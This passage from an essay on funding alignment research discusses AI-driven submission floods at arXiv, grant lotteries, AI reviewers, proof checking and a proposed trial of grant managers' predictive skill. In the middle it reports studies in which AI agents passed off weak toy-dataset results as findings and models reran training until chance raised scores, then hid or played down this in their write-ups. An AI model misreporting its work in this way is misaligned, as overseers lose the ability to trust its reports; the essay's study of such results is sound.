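AI has made papers and proposals much easier to write, but checking them still takes people's time. This can quickly overwhelm a review system. For example, arXiv, the main server where computer science researchers post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. These generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On October 1, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Gault (2026) reports that a fairly small share of authors were taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

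A grant program could face the same problem. In the example with 60 screened proposals, suppose AI helps people write another 60 that pass the screen but aren't valuable. A lottery would then fund an average of 0.7 valuable proposals instead of 1.3, and the manager who recognizes all four would fund 1.3 instead of 2.5. Applicants can also increase their chances in a lottery by sending more proposals, so a funder would need to limit each person or team to one entry.

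Other defenses against worthless proposals would bring back old biases against newcomers. In January arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. If an alignment funder did the same, it would receive fewer worthless proposals, but also fewer proposals from people nobody in the field knows yet.

AI can also review proposals, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents sent their own papers to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that human experts later found. Such reviews would help a funder reject bad proposals. But in the medical school experiment, experts close to a proposal's topic were probably harsher because they noticed more problems. An AI reviewer that lists every weakness could make that penalty worse, especially for an idea whose strengths are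 hard to put into words.

Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to see whether agents could do open-ended research themselves. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a conference. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They also dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget.

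*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result on a problem with a clear numerical measure. Two models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen, and each was given 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Their write-ups hid or played down the repetition, and a person had to check everything.

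These results suggest that funders should still pay people to choose questions and decide when an approach has failed. They also give funders a reason to move money toward work that is hard to evaluate. If agents can do engineering cheaply and improve anything with a reliable score, grants that pay people for that kind of work add less beyond what AI could soon do. But the evidence is limited and may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the authors knew that an AI had written the results, and newer models have already come out.

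AI has changed evaluation most for theoretical research. Many of OpenAI's October 2026 papers came with proofs that Lean can check. A funder could ask alignment theorists for the same, and would then no longer need a scarce expert to spend weeks checking each proof for mistakes.

The expert would still have to judge whether the theorem applies to real AI systems. Suppose a theorist proves that any AI system that is uncertain about its goals in a particular way will let people switch it off. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a real system is uncertain in that way or will remain so after more training. If funders start to prefer theory that comes with a checked proof, they may create measurability bias within theory by shifting money from the question of which assumptions are realistic to questions that are easier to formalize.

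### A trial an alignment funder could run

The obvious trial would have managers choose half of the grants and a lottery choose the other half. The LTFF made about 90 grants a year on average, so a similar fund could support 90 projects chosen by each method in two years. By the formula for lottery trials, the trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.48 standard deviations or more. That is a large difference to expect between two methods of choosing among proposals that have already passed the same screen.

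A funder could learn more from the same 180 grants by choosing all of them by lottery and testing whether managers can predict which will do well:

1. Reviewers screen proposals for competence, and specialists remove any that are too dangerous.
2. A draw chooses the winners.
3. Before the work begins, five managers with different views privately score each winner for expected value. They also score how easy it will be to tell whether the project succeeded.
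4. Two years after each award, raters from several camps judge the results without seeing the managers' scores.
5. The funder compares the scores with the ratings.

At half an hour per proposal, each manager would spend 90 hours on this over two years. At the LTFF's average grant size, the grants would cost about $7.6 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

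This design avoids the narrow range of scores that Lindner and Nakamura objected to in the NIH studies, because the draw would choose among screened proposals regardless of what the managers thought of them. Each funded project would also provide evidence about all five managers.

Raters would say whether a project had changed what they believe or plan to work on. The funder would also record whether another group had used the results, whether the work had advanced dangerous capabilities, and how many hours the staff had spent. It should report each camp's ratings separately, because a manager's scores may reflect shared views rather than skill if they predict only the ratings of people who agree with the manager.

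The trial could also test for measurability bias. Suppose managers give higher scores to projects whose success is easy to judge. That preference may be justified if those projects also earn better ratings later, but it is excessive if they don't. But two-year ratings favor quick results, so the funder should rate the projects again after five years to see whether the slower ones catch up.

With 180 projects, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24 between a manager's scores and the later ratings. To see what that is worth, suppose a third of the screened proposals can win. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, choosing the third with the highest scores improves the average project by

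1.09 × correlation

standard deviations compared with a lottery. A correlation of 0.24 therefore gives a gain of about 0.26. The trial that splits the awards between managers and a lottery would need about 620 projects to detect a gain that small.

Noise in the ratings would make the trial less sensitive. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, at the lower end of what Hesselberg and colleagues found in Norway, the funder could reliably detect only a true correlation of about 0.34 or higher. Testing five managers separately also increases the risk that one will look skilled by chance, so the funder should decide in advance to test their average score first.

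Managers may take less care over scores that don't affect any awards, and the trial wouldn't test their ability to recruit founders or improve a weak plan. The trial would also have little power to detect skill at picking rare breakthroughs. Suppose 10% of the projects in the half that a manager scored higher are major successes, compared with 5% in the other half. With 90 projects in each half, the trial would have at most about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.
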